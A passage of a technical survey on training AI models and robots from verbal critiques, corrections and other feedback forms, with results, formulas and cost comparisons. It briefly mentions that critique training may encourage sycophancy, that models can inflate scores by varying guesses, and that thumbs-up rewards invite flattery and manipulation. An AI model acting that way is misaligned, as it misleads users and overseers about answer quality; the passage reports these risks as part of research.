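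When every sampled answer to a question is wrong, Critique-GRPO has the policy revise each answer using a critique of it. The algorithm adds some of the revisions to the group of sampled answers, taking correct ones first, and computes advantages over the enlarged group. Average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 32.0% to 47.1%. Most of this gain comes from reinforcement learning itself, since Dr. GRPO reached 42.7% without critiques. Qwen3-8B scored 64.5% with Dr. GRPO and 68.3% with Critique-GRPO.

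Huang and colleagues extend the idea in a method called GOLF. It combines all the policy's failed answers to a question and the critiques in a single prompt, because different attempts may contain different parts of a solution. The policy then generates a new group of answers. If none of the original answers earned a reward, one successful revision replaces one of the failures. GOLF also trains the policy to revise, so that later revisions are better.

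A correct revision may contain steps that the policy would almost never write unaided, and these are the steps it most needs to learn. Let u be a token's probability given the question alone, divided by its probability when the policy wrote it with the critiques in view. In an ordinary update, the token's weight is proportional to u, so a token with u = 0.01 gets a hundredth of the weight of one with u = 1. GOLF replaces u with

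$$f(u) = \frac{u}{u + 0.1}$$

which gives these two tokens equal weight and gives the most weight to tokens with u near 0.1. Critique-GRPO uses a similar function.

On three mathematics competitions, Qwen3-8B averaged 57.2% with GRPO and 60.3% with GOLF. On open-ended requests, where a judge model gave the rewards, it averaged 67.0 with the same kind of reward but no critiques, and 69.3 with GOLF. GOLF also matched the final scores of training without critiques in fewer than half as many steps, though each GOLF step includes a second group of answers.

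The reported lead over Critique-GRPO is larger for Llama-3.1-8B (50.2 to 40.9), but nearly half of it comes from one score, a 69.7% length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval. That score is 61% higher than the result without critiques, while the paper's text reports an improvement of only 12.7% on that benchmark. The smaller lead for Qwen3-8B is therefore safer to rely on.

### Asking for an answer that earns praise

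*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't use revised answers. Its feedback-conditional policy is given a comment followed by the question, and learns to write the answer that received that comment. After training, the prompt includes a favourable comment, such as "correct and clear". RECAP trains robots in much the same way, but with a positive or negative flag instead of a comment.

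If o is an answer and c a comment, the ideal policy is

$$\pi(o \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\,p(c \mid x, o)$$

where π_ref is the original model and p is the probability that the answer receives the comment. Suppose the original model solves a problem 20% of the time, and the critic praises 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Praised correct answers then make up 18% of all answers and praised wrong ones 8%. A policy asked for a praised answer should therefore be right 18/26, or 69%, of the time. A second stage of training builds on this. The policy writes answers under favourable comments, the critic comments on those answers, and the policy trains on the new pairs.

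Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with comments from GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and to 38.7% after the second. Training with GRPO on numeric scores from the same OpenAI model gave 38.4%. The policy had learned what the comments meant, since it solved 68.5% of MATH-500 when given a favourable comment and 17.1% when given a harsh one. With a less effective training schedule, the average was only 35.3%.

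Comments about length caused a feedback loop. The policy wrote short answers when asked for concise ones, the critic praised them for being concise, and training made the next answers shorter still, so Luo and colleagues had to remove such comments. The updates use no numeric reward, but the method still depends on scores and correctness checks. GPT-5-nano's scores determined which comments counted as favourable, and the first stage kept only questions that the original model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly.

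### Eight failures on one problem

Suppose a policy answers a hard question eight times and gets it wrong every time. The table shows what each method can learn if rewards are 0 or 1. The middle column also assumes that the algorithm adds one correct revision to the group or swaps it for one of the wrong answers.

| Method | One revision is correct | Every revision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Writes no revisions and learns nothing | The same |
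| RLTF, self-distillation | Advantage of +1 for giving the revised answer unaided | No lesson for the first answer |
| RLTF, feedback modelling | Learns to predict the critiques | Learns to predict the critiques |
| Critique-GRPO | +0.89 for the revision, −0.11 for each failure | Nothing |
| GOLF | +0.875 for the revision, −0.125 for each of the seven remaining failures | Nothing |
| Feedback-conditional policy | Writes no revisions, but learns which comment each wrong answer received | The same |

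Self-distillation, Critique-GRPO and GOLF all need the policy to be able to follow the critique at least once. GOLF reduced the share of groups with no reward by 32% during training on open-ended requests, so the policy manages this fairly often, but GOLF still learned nothing from many groups. Feedback modelling and the feedback-conditional policy always have a training signal, but it is less direct. The feedback-conditional policy makes a wrong answer more likely when the prompt contains the matching criticism. To solve the problem, it has to generalise from answers that earned praise on other questions.

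### How much the critic contributes

When a large model explains an 8-billion-parameter model's mistakes, some of the gain may come from knowledge transferred from the large model. None of the baselines in Song and colleagues' main comparison imitates Qwen3-235B's own solutions, so their results cannot separate this transfer from the benefit of critiques. Critique-GRPO's main critic, GPT-4o, was also much stronger than the policy. In GOLF's mathematics experiments, the critiques drew on the reference answer.

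A stronger critic does not seem necessary, however. Critique-GRPO raised Qwen3-8B to 68.1% when the model critiqued its own answers and to 68.3% when GPT-4o critiqued them. Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly higher with critiques from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write them (48.0%) than with critiques from GPT-4o (47.1%).

The explanations themselves also account for only part of Critique-GRPO's advantage. The table breaks down what the critique contained.

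| Critique | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (Dr. GRPO) | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| "Incorrect" | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| "Incorrect", plus the right answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Step-by-step critique | 47.1% | 68.3% |

More than two-fifths of the gain came from having the policy try again after seeing the word "incorrect". Disclosing the correct answer added little, so copying it cannot explain the results. When Zhang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, revisions based on critiques added 0.6 points, choosing the better revisions added 0.7, and giving more weight to unlikely tokens added 3.1. The weighting step depends on the revisions, but its larger gain suggests that how the algorithm learns from a revision matters as much as how the policy came to write it. Training with ordinary GRPO and then imitating correct revisions reached only 43.2%.

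The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Two competitions with a total of only 70 problems account for over four-fifths of the 4.4-point gain on Qwen2.5-7B. When Huang and colleagues ran Critique-GRPO on Qwen3-8B, it averaged 57.0% on their three competitions, no better than GRPO's 57.2%. They ran the model without its long reasoning mode, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

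Luo and colleagues' experiment controls for the critic most directly, because GPT-5-nano supplied both the comments for their feedback-conditional policy and the scores for GRPO. In mathematics, the two methods did about equally well, so the comments had no clear advantage over the scores. On science and general reasoning, the feedback-conditional policy scored 47.8% and GRPO 43.9%, but GRPO reached 47.5% when it started from a model that had first imitated correct answers.

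Critiques seem to matter more when a program cannot check the answer. Removing them from GOLF lowered its average by 18.9% on open-ended requests but by only 4.9% in mathematics. Hiding the policy's other attempts, which contain nothing from a stronger model, lowered the mathematics average more, by 6.6%.

### Learning to use feedback in conversation

When a user critiques a model's answer in conversation, the model needs to make good use of the critique. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues found in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) that Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5 still failed many hard problems after several rounds of hints. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong formula three times, despite precise corrections.

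The Google DeepMind researchers train a student model in dialogue with a teacher. The teacher can be the same model, but it also sees the reference solution or test results. After each wrong answer, the teacher gives a hint without revealing the solution, and the student earns a reward of 1 if it solves the problem within the allowed number of turns. According to an automatic check, the teacher gave away the solution in only 0.3% of cases, though a good hint can supply the hardest step without stating the answer.

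Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash in this way on mathematics alone. With a teacher's help, its average score on abstract puzzles, programming and language puzzles rose from 31.9% to 38.9%, while reinforcement learning on single answers left it unchanged. Two-thirds of the gain came from the language puzzles. On ten other multi-turn tasks without a teacher, such as playing poker and solving a maze, the average rose from 46.9 to 51.7, but the score for editing code fell from 21.3 to 18.7.

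A related study from the same laboratory, *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026), supports the view that the student learns to use feedback and does not just absorb the teacher's knowledge. The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B with teachers of different strengths. Stronger teachers gave more useful hints at test time, but the teacher's strength during training made little difference. To allow for the extra computation, they also gave single-answer training four times as many answers per problem. The resulting model did as well on the first turn but fell behind in later turns. Both studies count a problem as solved if any turn contains the right answer, so a model can also score higher by varying its guesses.

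The training also helped when users revealed a problem bit by bit. On mathematics problems presented this way, Gemma's accuracy rose from 62.7% to 69.9%, compared with 63.7% after single-answer training. Cook and colleagues encouraged questions by first having the model imitate dialogues in which the student asked for useful information after a wrong answer. After reinforcement learning, the model was over five times as likely as the original to ask for clarification.

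Klissarov and colleagues also trained their student to predict the teacher's hints without seeing the reference solution, much as in feedback modelling. The student could then act as its own teacher, and it did better with its own hints than with those from a teacher that knew the solution. This result is more encouraging than those of most earlier attempts at self-correction, which relied on prompting alone.

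When the teacher knows the solution, its corrections are nearly always right, so this training rewards the student for accepting corrections and gives it little practice in rejecting bad ones. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that the training might encourage sycophancy and leave the question to further research.

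## Correcting robots and game agents in words

Unlike a chatbot, which can respond to a critique in words, a robot has to turn the critique into movement. Suppose a robot arm is about to lift a dinner plate and an observer says, "You are gripping too near the edge." Many arms take commands of seven numbers: three move the gripper, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. The comment contains none of these numbers. To act on it, the robot has to find the plate in its camera images, recognize that "the edge" means the plate's edge and not the table's, and work out the direction from the gripper to the middle of the plate. It also has to decide how far to move, and when.

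Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) point out in *OopsieRecover* that a corrective movement does not show which property of the movement mattered. If a person steers the gripper five centimetres inwards, the robot cannot tell whether the old grip was too near the edge, too high or at the wrong angle.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) connect instructions to movements, but *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) notes that their developers did not explicitly design the representation of actions to match distinctions in language. Developers train the models to reproduce demonstrated movements closely and assume that this preserves the link to language. A two-centimetre error is small by that measure, but it may mean that the robot grips an object by the rim instead of somewhere safe.

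### Inferring a reward from a comment

People can give a game agent written instructions before it starts. In one study that Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi (2024) describe in *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments*, an agent playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge earned extra reward for completing each instruction. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, instead work backwards from comments that people make after watching the agent. They assume that the speaker's reward is a weighted sum of features:

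$$R(s,a) = w^\top \phi(s,a)$$

Here φ records which features are present when the agent takes action a in state s, such as "grips near the edge", and w is how much the speaker likes or dislikes each one. A program splits a comment into a number for its sentiment, ζ, and the features it refers to, f. Bayesian linear regression then finds the weights:

$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(f^\top w,\ \sigma^2)$$

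The entries of f add up to one, so the sentiment should equal the average weight of the features the comment refers to, plus some noise. Sumers and colleagues start each weight at 0 with a standard deviation of 5, and set σ² to 0.5. If the plate comment has a sentiment of −10, the weight of "grips near the edge" drops to −9.8 and the others stay at 0. If the person says only "bad grip", the program applies the sentiment to everything the robot did. With four features present, each weight drops to −9.3, including those of the harmless features, and the agent needs more comments to find out which one the person objected to. A suggestion such as "you should have held the middle" refers to an action the agent did not take, so the program uses the features of that action.

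In one experiment, 104 pairs of people played a simple game. One person, the learner, steered a virtual robot for 8 seconds to collect coloured shapes. The other, the teacher, could see what the shapes were worth and then sent written feedback. Over ten levels, teachers tended to start with descriptions, such as which colour was valuable, and switch to praise and criticism as the learner improved. Only 6% of the rounds contained a suggestion about what the learner should have done.

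Another 148 people then each taught one of three programs. The "literal" program used a standard sentiment tool and recognised shapes and colours by keywords. The "pragmatic" one also treated a bare mention, such as "pink circles", as praise, and treated features the teacher left out as probably not worth pursuing. The third was a neural network trained on the first group's messages.

| Learner | Average share of the highest possible score |
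|---|---|
| Literal program | 34.7% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic program | 42.8% |
| Person | 44.3% |

The pragmatic program came close to the human learners, even though only the humans could see their scores. When the researchers replayed one kind of message at a time, the program scored 58.2% with descriptions, 50.4% with praise and criticism, and 31.7% with suggestions.

All three programs might misinterpret the plate comment, because its only sign of criticism is the word "too". If the sentiment tool scored it as neutral, the literal program would treat the edge as irrelevant, and the pragmatic one would treat the comment as praise. The network misread critical descriptions, which were rare in its training data. Newer language models should interpret such sentences better, but the method also requires someone to define "near the edge" as a feature in advance. *Flexible Language-Guided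 Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses language models to revise the list of features. A person's correction can add a missing feature, broaden an overly specific one or hide an irrelevant one, and the robot then learns its reward from demonstrations.

Bahety and colleagues combine words with movement. A person takes over the controls, fixes the problem and describes it. A vision-language model then writes a cost, which works like a negative reward:

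$$C = G\,(C_{\text{correction}} + \lambda\, C_{\text{task}})$$

G is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise. For the plate, G might become 1 as the gripper approaches, C_correction would increase towards the rim, and C_task would keep the robot from staying away from the plate entirely. The system represents objects and their parts as sets of points in space, so "edge" refers to something it can measure. It also checks each proposed cost against the recorded corrections. The VLA then suggests several movements, and the robot makes the one with the lowest predicted cost. With five to eight corrections per task, task progress on real robots reached 61.0%, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. The VLA does not change, so the robot can only choose among movements the VLA already proposes.

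### Replacing the command or the movement

A correction can also tell the robot directly what to do. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between two policies. Every four seconds, a high-level policy looks at recent camera images and picks a short command, such as "pick up the sponge". A low-level policy turns the command and the current images into joint positions for two arms. A person who sees a mistake says "stop" and then gives another command, which overrides the high-level policy's choice. For the plate, the speaker would do better to say "move towards the middle" than to complain, because the low-level policy learned from commands.

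The system saves the spoken command as training data, along with the images from that moment and from the two seconds before the interruption, to allow for reaction time. Further training then makes the high-level policy more likely to give the same command in a similar scene. This is imitation learning in which the actions are sentences, and it leaves the low-level policy unchanged.

People with no background in computer science or robotics research gave the spoken corrections. The table shows how often the robot completed successive stages of each task over 20 trials, and the range of percentage-point gains across those stages.

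| Task | Before corrections | Gain with live corrections | Gain after training, without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing one, two and three items in a bag | 65%, 20%, 0% | 25–50 | 20–45 |
| Adding one, two and three ingredients to trail mix | 55%, 35%, 20% | 30–45 | 15–20 |
| Picking up a plate and sponge, then cleaning the plate | 85%, 60% | 15–25 | 15–25 |

After training, the high-level policy issued its own corrections, such as opening the gripper wider before trying to grasp again. But the robot still failed often even when a person corrected it live, so Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress depends on the low-level policy. Verbal corrections can only trigger movements that policy has already learned, such as a wiggle to free a snagged object.

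A model can also write the instructions. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) searches for wordings that make a frozen VLA succeed more often than the original instruction does, then trains a model to produce them.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, use a person's comment to change the robot's recorded movements. The person watches the robot, stops it when it goes wrong and types what it should have done. Since people take one or two seconds to react, the researchers assume the mistake lies in the last stretch before the stop. A large language model receives the positions of the gripper and the objects as numbers, along with a list of small movements, and picks the movement that best fits the comment. If the gripper is at 30 on the left–right axis and the middle of the plate is at 10, it should pick a movement of −20. The program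 replaces every action in that last stretch with the chosen movement, and the policy learns to imitate the altered record.

Success rates improved by an average of 17.8% with typed comments alone, and by 20.0% overall. Unlike Shi and colleagues' system, this one changes the policy that moves the arm, so a comment can teach it a movement it did not make. But it needs the objects' positions as numbers, which a camera-based robot has to estimate first.

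### Learning from comments on imperfect demonstrations

Robot developers often have a few expert demonstrations and many clumsy ones. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a program to comment on every action in both sets. The program measures things such as the distance between gripper and object, then fills in a template with the stage of the task, whether the action is good or bad, and how to move. For a clumsy grip, it might give the stage as grasping the plate, label the action bad and recommend a gentle move to the left.

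A small language model, the captioner, learns to predict the comment from the state and the action. The researchers then freeze it and use it to train the policy. If ℓ(a) is the captioner's average surprise per token at the expert's comment when it sees action a, the loss is

$$L = \lVert a^E - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \max\big(0,\ \ell(\hat a) - \ell(a^E)\big)$$

where a^E is the expert's action and â is the policy's. The first term is ordinary imitation. The second penalises an action that would have earned a different comment. Suppose the captioner gives each word of the expert's comment a probability of 0.8 when it sees the expert's grip, and 0.5 when it sees the policy's grip near the edge. The penalty before weighting is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. Because the captioner is a neural network, the training algorithm can calculate how to change the numbers in the action to make the expert's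 comment more likely. The comments thus affect the movement without anyone translating them into directions. The finished policy does not use the captioner, so it cannot take a new comment from a user.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks, including parking a car, putting a lid on a box and hammering a nail. For comparison, they reduced the comments to a single number or to categories. The table shows average success rates across the tasks for a simple network and for a diffusion policy, which builds an action by gradually removing noise.

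| Signal added to the expert's actions | Simple network | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 79.1% |
| One number | 73.3% | 78.0% |
| Categories | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Comments in words | 79.2% | 82.6% |

Feedback in words gave the best results on average, but for the simple network, more than half of its lead over categories came from the hammering task. On the parking and lid tasks, the simple network did slightly better with categories, which cover the same three components as the comments. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for detailed feedback than for feedback in sentences.

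It also provides little evidence about comments from people. When o4-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the comments for the lid task, the simple network succeeded 55.2% of the time, compared with 80.4% for the template's comments and 55.6% when those were shuffled at random. The model's advice on how to move matched the template's only 18.8% of the time. With a larger captioner, the diffusion policy's success rate rose to 71.2% on o4-mini's comments, slightly above its 69.2% with the template, so model-written comments can help some policies. The simple network succeeded 68.0% of the time with accurate comments in a wordier, more human style. Human comments would probably vary even more.

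### Which bowl, when and how hard

People often identify objects by their position, and robots often misunderstand these descriptions. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, examined how two VLAs failed on 90 simulated tasks outside their training. In about half of the instructions that failed, the VLA misread a relative position. Asked for "the middle bowl", it chose the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the one in the middle of the row on the table. The study looked at instructions, but a correction such as "no, the one behind it" also requires the robot to interpret relative positions. Pointing would often be clearer, but Shi and colleagues' system cannot make good use of gestures.

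Comments, like key presses, arrive late, and the robot may already have lifted the plate by then. Stopping the robot or relabelling its past actions helps it learn from the mistake but does not undo a spill. In the trail-mix task, a person could keep the nuts from spilling only by speaking before the robot poured.

Force and distance are harder to put into words. In 22–23% of the failing instructions, the VLA had the right target and plan but moved too far, too little or too weakly. For these cases, Kwon and colleagues have a person watch a recording of the failure and write a correction such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, converts it into a direction, a size and a time window, with "more" meaning 50–80% of the largest step the controller allows. The program then adds this movement to the VLA's own in later attempts.

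After researchers moved the base of a real robot, it picked up and placed familiar objects successfully in only 10 of 30 trials in each of two conditions. With a one-sentence correction for each failing run of ten trials, it succeeded in all 30 trials in both conditions. With a new object, corrections raised the number of successes from 2 to 24. The robot failed every time at folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with or without a correction, because it abandoned the plan after one step at most.

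The researchers wrote all the sentences themselves, so ordinary users may not judge size and timing as well. When GPT-5 mini watched the simulated failures and wrote the corrections, it fixed none of the failures in up to ten attempts. The push is also the same each time, whether or not the robot needs it. On a simulated task with a mug and a microwave, one correction rescued 5 of 9 failed attempts but spoiled 8 of the 41 that had succeeded without it. A person watching live would have had no reason to correct the robot during those 41 attempts.

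## How much each form tells the learner, and what it costs

Kwon and colleagues' robot needed one written correction per failing run, while the robots that learned with RL Token needed hundreds of labelled attempts per task. The tasks and methods differ too much for a fair comparison, but one reason for the gap is that a sentence can contain more information than a label. Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the amount needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers.

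### The most that a signal can carry

If a signal takes the value i with probability pᵢ, the average information it carries is at most

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

which is greatest when every value is equally likely. A yes or no therefore carries at most 1 bit, and a score from 0 to 10 at most log₂ 11 = 3.46. A choice between two answers also carries at most 1. The 36 pairs from an InstructGPT ranking of nine answers carry at most 18.5 bits between them, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has already settled A against C.

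Few signals reach these limits. If a robot succeeds in 1% of its attempts, a success carries 6.6 bits because it is rare, but a failure carries only 0.014. The average is 0.08 bits per attempt, so the robot needs about 12 labelled attempts to receive one bit.

Noise lowers every ceiling. If a judge picks the wrong one of two labels with probability e, a label can carry at most

$$1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

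bits, or 0.53 when e is 10%. People who judged the same robot clips twice gave the same yes-or-no answer 76.3% of the time. Random errors on about 14% of the clips would produce that figure, and would leave 0.42 bits. On a scale from 0 to 10, suppose a score is equally likely to be right or to be off by one or two points in either direction. Each attempt could then get any of five scores, and the ceiling drops to roughly log₂ 11 − log₂ 5 = 1.1 bits. Rare successes are also vulnerable. In the 1% example, a detector that mislabels 5% of successes and 5% of failures cuts the average from 0.08 to 0.04 bits.

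A critique can carry far more information. Twenty words from a vocabulary of 50,000 could carry 312 bits, but most of that capacity goes on grammar, tone and remarks the learner could have predicted. A comment is useful to the extent that it reduces the learner's uncertainty about the task, so "Unfortunately this isn't right, so please go through your working again" carries no more useful information than "wrong". If a learner calculates 17 × 24 in four steps and gets 398, and the mistake is equally likely to be in any of them, naming the faulty step carries 2 bits. Supplying the correct number as well carries more.

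### Preferences, scores and comments on the same answers

HelpSteer3, Nvidia's collection of human feedback, allows a direct measurement of how much each form tells the learner, because its annotators chose the better of two answers, scored how much better it was and explained their choice. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, uses a simple classifier to predict from these data which answer the majority of annotators preferred. The classifier is given one annotator's choice, then also the score, then also the comment. The drop in its uncertainty at each stage estimates how many bits that form adds. The choice supplied most of the information, and the scores and comments added little.

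The test favours preferences, however, because its target is the annotators' majority preference, and each annotator's choice counts towards that majority. If three annotators flipped coins instead of reading the answers, each flip would still match the majority 75% of the time, which is worth 0.19 bits. The comments were also at a disadvantage because a small network compressed each one into 384 numbers before it reached the classifier, which may well lose a detail such as which product in a sum is wrong.

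The comments were much more informative about how strongly an annotator preferred the chosen answer. They carried 0.89 bits about this beyond what the choice itself revealed, and about zero when the researchers shuffled them among annotators. Part of this may be trivial, since an annotator who writes "much better" has stated the strength. The survey's test provides no evidence for its claim that comments help explain why annotators disagree, because the test predicts disagreement from the answers alone. The survey acknowledges that the value of each form depends on the objective, since a preference is enough to establish which answer people like, but finding the faulty step in a chain of reasoning takes more detailed feedback.

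### Training on several forms

The HelpSteer3 analysis trained no agent. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained simulated robots and driving agents on six forms of feedback in ten environments. A program generated all of it from the true reward and from expert policies:

- ratings of short clips from 1 to 10
- preferences between two clips
- expert demonstrations
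- corrections, which pair a clip with a better one
- descriptions, which give the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions
- preferences between two such groups

Despite their name, the descriptions contain no words. For each form, the researchers trained a reward model on about 10,000 examples, then used PPO to train agents on that model's scores.

Preferences between clips, the usual choice, had no clear advantage. Descriptions and preferences between groups generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best in a swimming task. When the researchers added noise, reward models trained on descriptions lost the least accuracy, while those trained on ratings and on preferences between clips lost more. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, particularly with corrections, perhaps because it kept the reward model from fitting small differences between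 nearly identical clips.

The comparison matches the forms by number of examples rather than by human effort. A description gives the reward model the value of a particular situation, whereas a rating covers up to 50 steps and the model must work out how much each step contributed. Few people could assign accurate values to 10,000 groups of joint angles and motor commands. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect and that real errors may not resemble the random noise they added.

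Averaging all six reward models worked about as well as the best single form for a running robot. For a walking one, it did no better than the average single form, and sometimes worse. Weighting each model by its confidence did not solve the problem. *MAVRL* (2026) instead trains one reward model on all the forms together, using Bayes' rule. If w stands for the unknown reward and D₁ and D₂ are, say, a set of ratings and a set of preferences, then

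$$P(w \mid D_1, D_2) \propto P(w)\,P(D_1 \mid w)\,P(D_2 \mid w)$$

Feedback in each form rules out rewards under which that feedback would be improbable, so nobody has to set the weights by hand. The paper reports more accurate rewards and more robust policies than with single forms. But the rule relies on a correct model of how people produce each form, and a rater whose standards drift would make its reward estimates less accurate. Kaufmann and colleagues describe giving the forms separate jobs instead of merging them, such as using one for the goal and another for safety limits.

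### Which forms a language model gets right

Language models now supply much of this feedback, and their accuracy varies with the form of feedback. In *How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?*, Li and Zhong (2025) asked models whether an action was the best available, which of two actions was better, and which action the agent should take. They checked the replies against an expert policy. The table shows the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, the strongest text model they tested.

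| Task | Best action or not | Better of two | Names the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid beside a cliff | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Walking through four rooms | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Household chores, in text | 76% | 83% | 83% |
| Crafting tools to find a diamond | 91% | 89% | 78% |
| Lifting an object with a robot arm | 46% | 56% | 0% |

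Smaller models were better at judging actions than recommending them. In the key-and-door task, Llama 3.1 8B judged single actions correctly 78% of the time but named the best action only 44% of the time. Li and Zhong conclude that judgements and preferences are generally the easiest forms of feedback to provide.

Equally accurate forms of feedback can still carry different amounts of information. The crafting task has 201 possible actions. If each were equally likely to be the best, advice that is right 78% of the time would carry about 5 bits, while a yes or no that is right 91% of the time carries at most 0.56 bits. Small models also tended to label actions as wrong, a bias that accuracy can hide when most actions are wrong.

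Every text model failed on the robot arm because it had to work out movements from lists of coordinates. Models that saw an image were better at choosing between two movements, with up to 82% accuracy, but they still almost never named the right movement on their own. Comparisons are therefore a better first choice than corrections for automatic robot feedback. Li and Zhong did not train an agent, so how much one would learn from these comparisons is unknown.

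### Why a correction can save so many attempts

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, ask how many attempts a learner needs if it gets comments but never sees its reward. Their learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each a full description of how the task works, and discards those the comments contradict. They measure difficulty by roughly how many attempts in a row can each leave the learner in real doubt about the reward of the next.

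Suppose a solution has L steps, each with n options, and only one sequence is correct. The middle column shows how the difficulty grows, ignoring constant factors, and the last column gives the result for five steps with ten options each.

| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty | n = 10, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | nᴸ | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | nL | 50 |
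| How to correct the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The full solution | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a task has five steps with ten options each, and only one sequence is correct. With only a yes or no, the learner has to try whole sequences. A blind guess is right once in 100,000 attempts, so the label gives less than 0.0002 bits of information on average. If the feedback locates the first mistake, the learner can find the right first step in at most ten attempts, then do the same for each later step. If the feedback also corrects the mistake, the learner doesn't have to search for the right step.

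More generally, Xu and colleagues prove that comments are no harder to learn from than rewards, by their measure, if the comments distinguish between hypotheses at least as well as the rewards would. The guarantees for their algorithm rest on three assumptions:

- Given a hypothesis, the learner can work out what reward any action would earn, and the true hypothesis is among those it considers.
- The learner can tell whether a comment contradicts a hypothesis.
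- Comments may contain errors, but on average they fit the true hypothesis at least as well as any other.

A critic who repeatedly says that 7 × 24 is 178, when it is 168, violates the last assumption. The example also exaggerates the benefit for language models, which don't guess blindly. For a model that already solves a problem 15% of the time, a right-or-wrong label carries 0.61 bits, which helps explain why DeepSeek could train R1-Zero without comments.

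The theory concerns an agent that learns from comments as it acts, while its weights stay fixed. In the practical version, a language model writes several hypotheses that fit the comments so far and scores possible actions under each. If one action is best under every hypothesis, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it tries the action with the highest score under any single hypothesis. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, this earned more reward in Battleship and Minesweeper than asking the model to reason to a single action. The method works only if the model's hypotheses are varied and faithful to the comments, and Xu and colleagues say the evidence on that is mixed.

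*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) deals with comments that the learner misreads. Its method tests each requirement it extracts from a comment before relying on it. On a film-recommendation task, it succeeded 73% of the time within 20 tries, versus at most 42% for methods that only used prompting. It also handled misread requirements better than a method that simply accumulates requirements, provided it could reliably detect the false ones.

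### What the feedback costs

In the summarisation study, a critique took about three times as long as a comparison (183 seconds against 62), so it has to teach the model about as much as three comparisons to justify the extra time. Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) measured the effort people put into four forms of feedback in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*. They had 136 people check descriptions of short videos for up to half an hour. Each person either answered yes or no, marked the wrong words, replaced them, or wrote freely.

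Yes-or-no answers were the fastest to give, followed by marking words. Replacing words and writing free text took longest, with no significant difference between them. Free text scored highest for quality overall, partly because writers could earn extra credit for adding correct details, while a yes or no could score only 0 or 1. But people rushed their free text in the last quarter of the session, and its quality fell below that of marking or replacing words. This is a reason to keep sessions short when collecting written comments.

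The researchers then trained two vision-language models to judge whether a description was accurate, with the feedback included in the prompt.

| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words marked | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words replaced | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

The ranking is weak evidence, since the test used only ten videos and a "no" in the prompt already answers the question. In a more instructive follow-up, another language model rewrote the replacements as full sentences, and Video-LLaVA's accuracy rose from 68% to 82%. When the same model expanded a bare yes or no in this way, accuracy fell from 65% to 26%, because the added text contained invented reasons, which introduced errors and no new information about the video.

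Disagreement among raters makes feedback more expensive. Nvidia discarded about half of its HelpSteer2 ratings to reach good agreement, which roughly doubled the cost of each rating it kept. Raters' expertise also matters, as the difference between translation ratings from careful bilingual students and those from eBay shoppers showed.

Computing often takes less time than giving human feedback. Metz and colleagues needed 10 to 30 minutes to fit a reward model and about an hour to train a simulated robot for a million steps. White and colleagues' participants made 8.7 comparisons a minute, a pace at which one person would need 19 hours to make 10,000. DeepSeek's programs scored 5.3 million answers for R1-Zero, which would take a person about three years of full-time work at four seconds per answer.

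The table sets these costs beside the sources, failures and successes of each form.

| Form | Source | Main cost | Typical failure | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad, per action | A person watching | Constant attention, usually for minutes | Late presses, too much praise, changing standards | Simple games, small wheeled robots |
| Success or failure, per attempt | A person or a success detector | Hundreds of robot attempts | Hard credit assignment, false successes | Folding laundry, making espresso, plugging in cables |
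| Thumbs up or down | Users | Almost nothing per click | Flattery and manipulation | Chatbots, alongside other rewards |
| Pairwise preference | A person or a model | About 7 seconds for two robot clips, 62 for two summaries | Lost size of the gap, hard choices between similar outputs | Summaries, chatbots, teaching a robot a movement |
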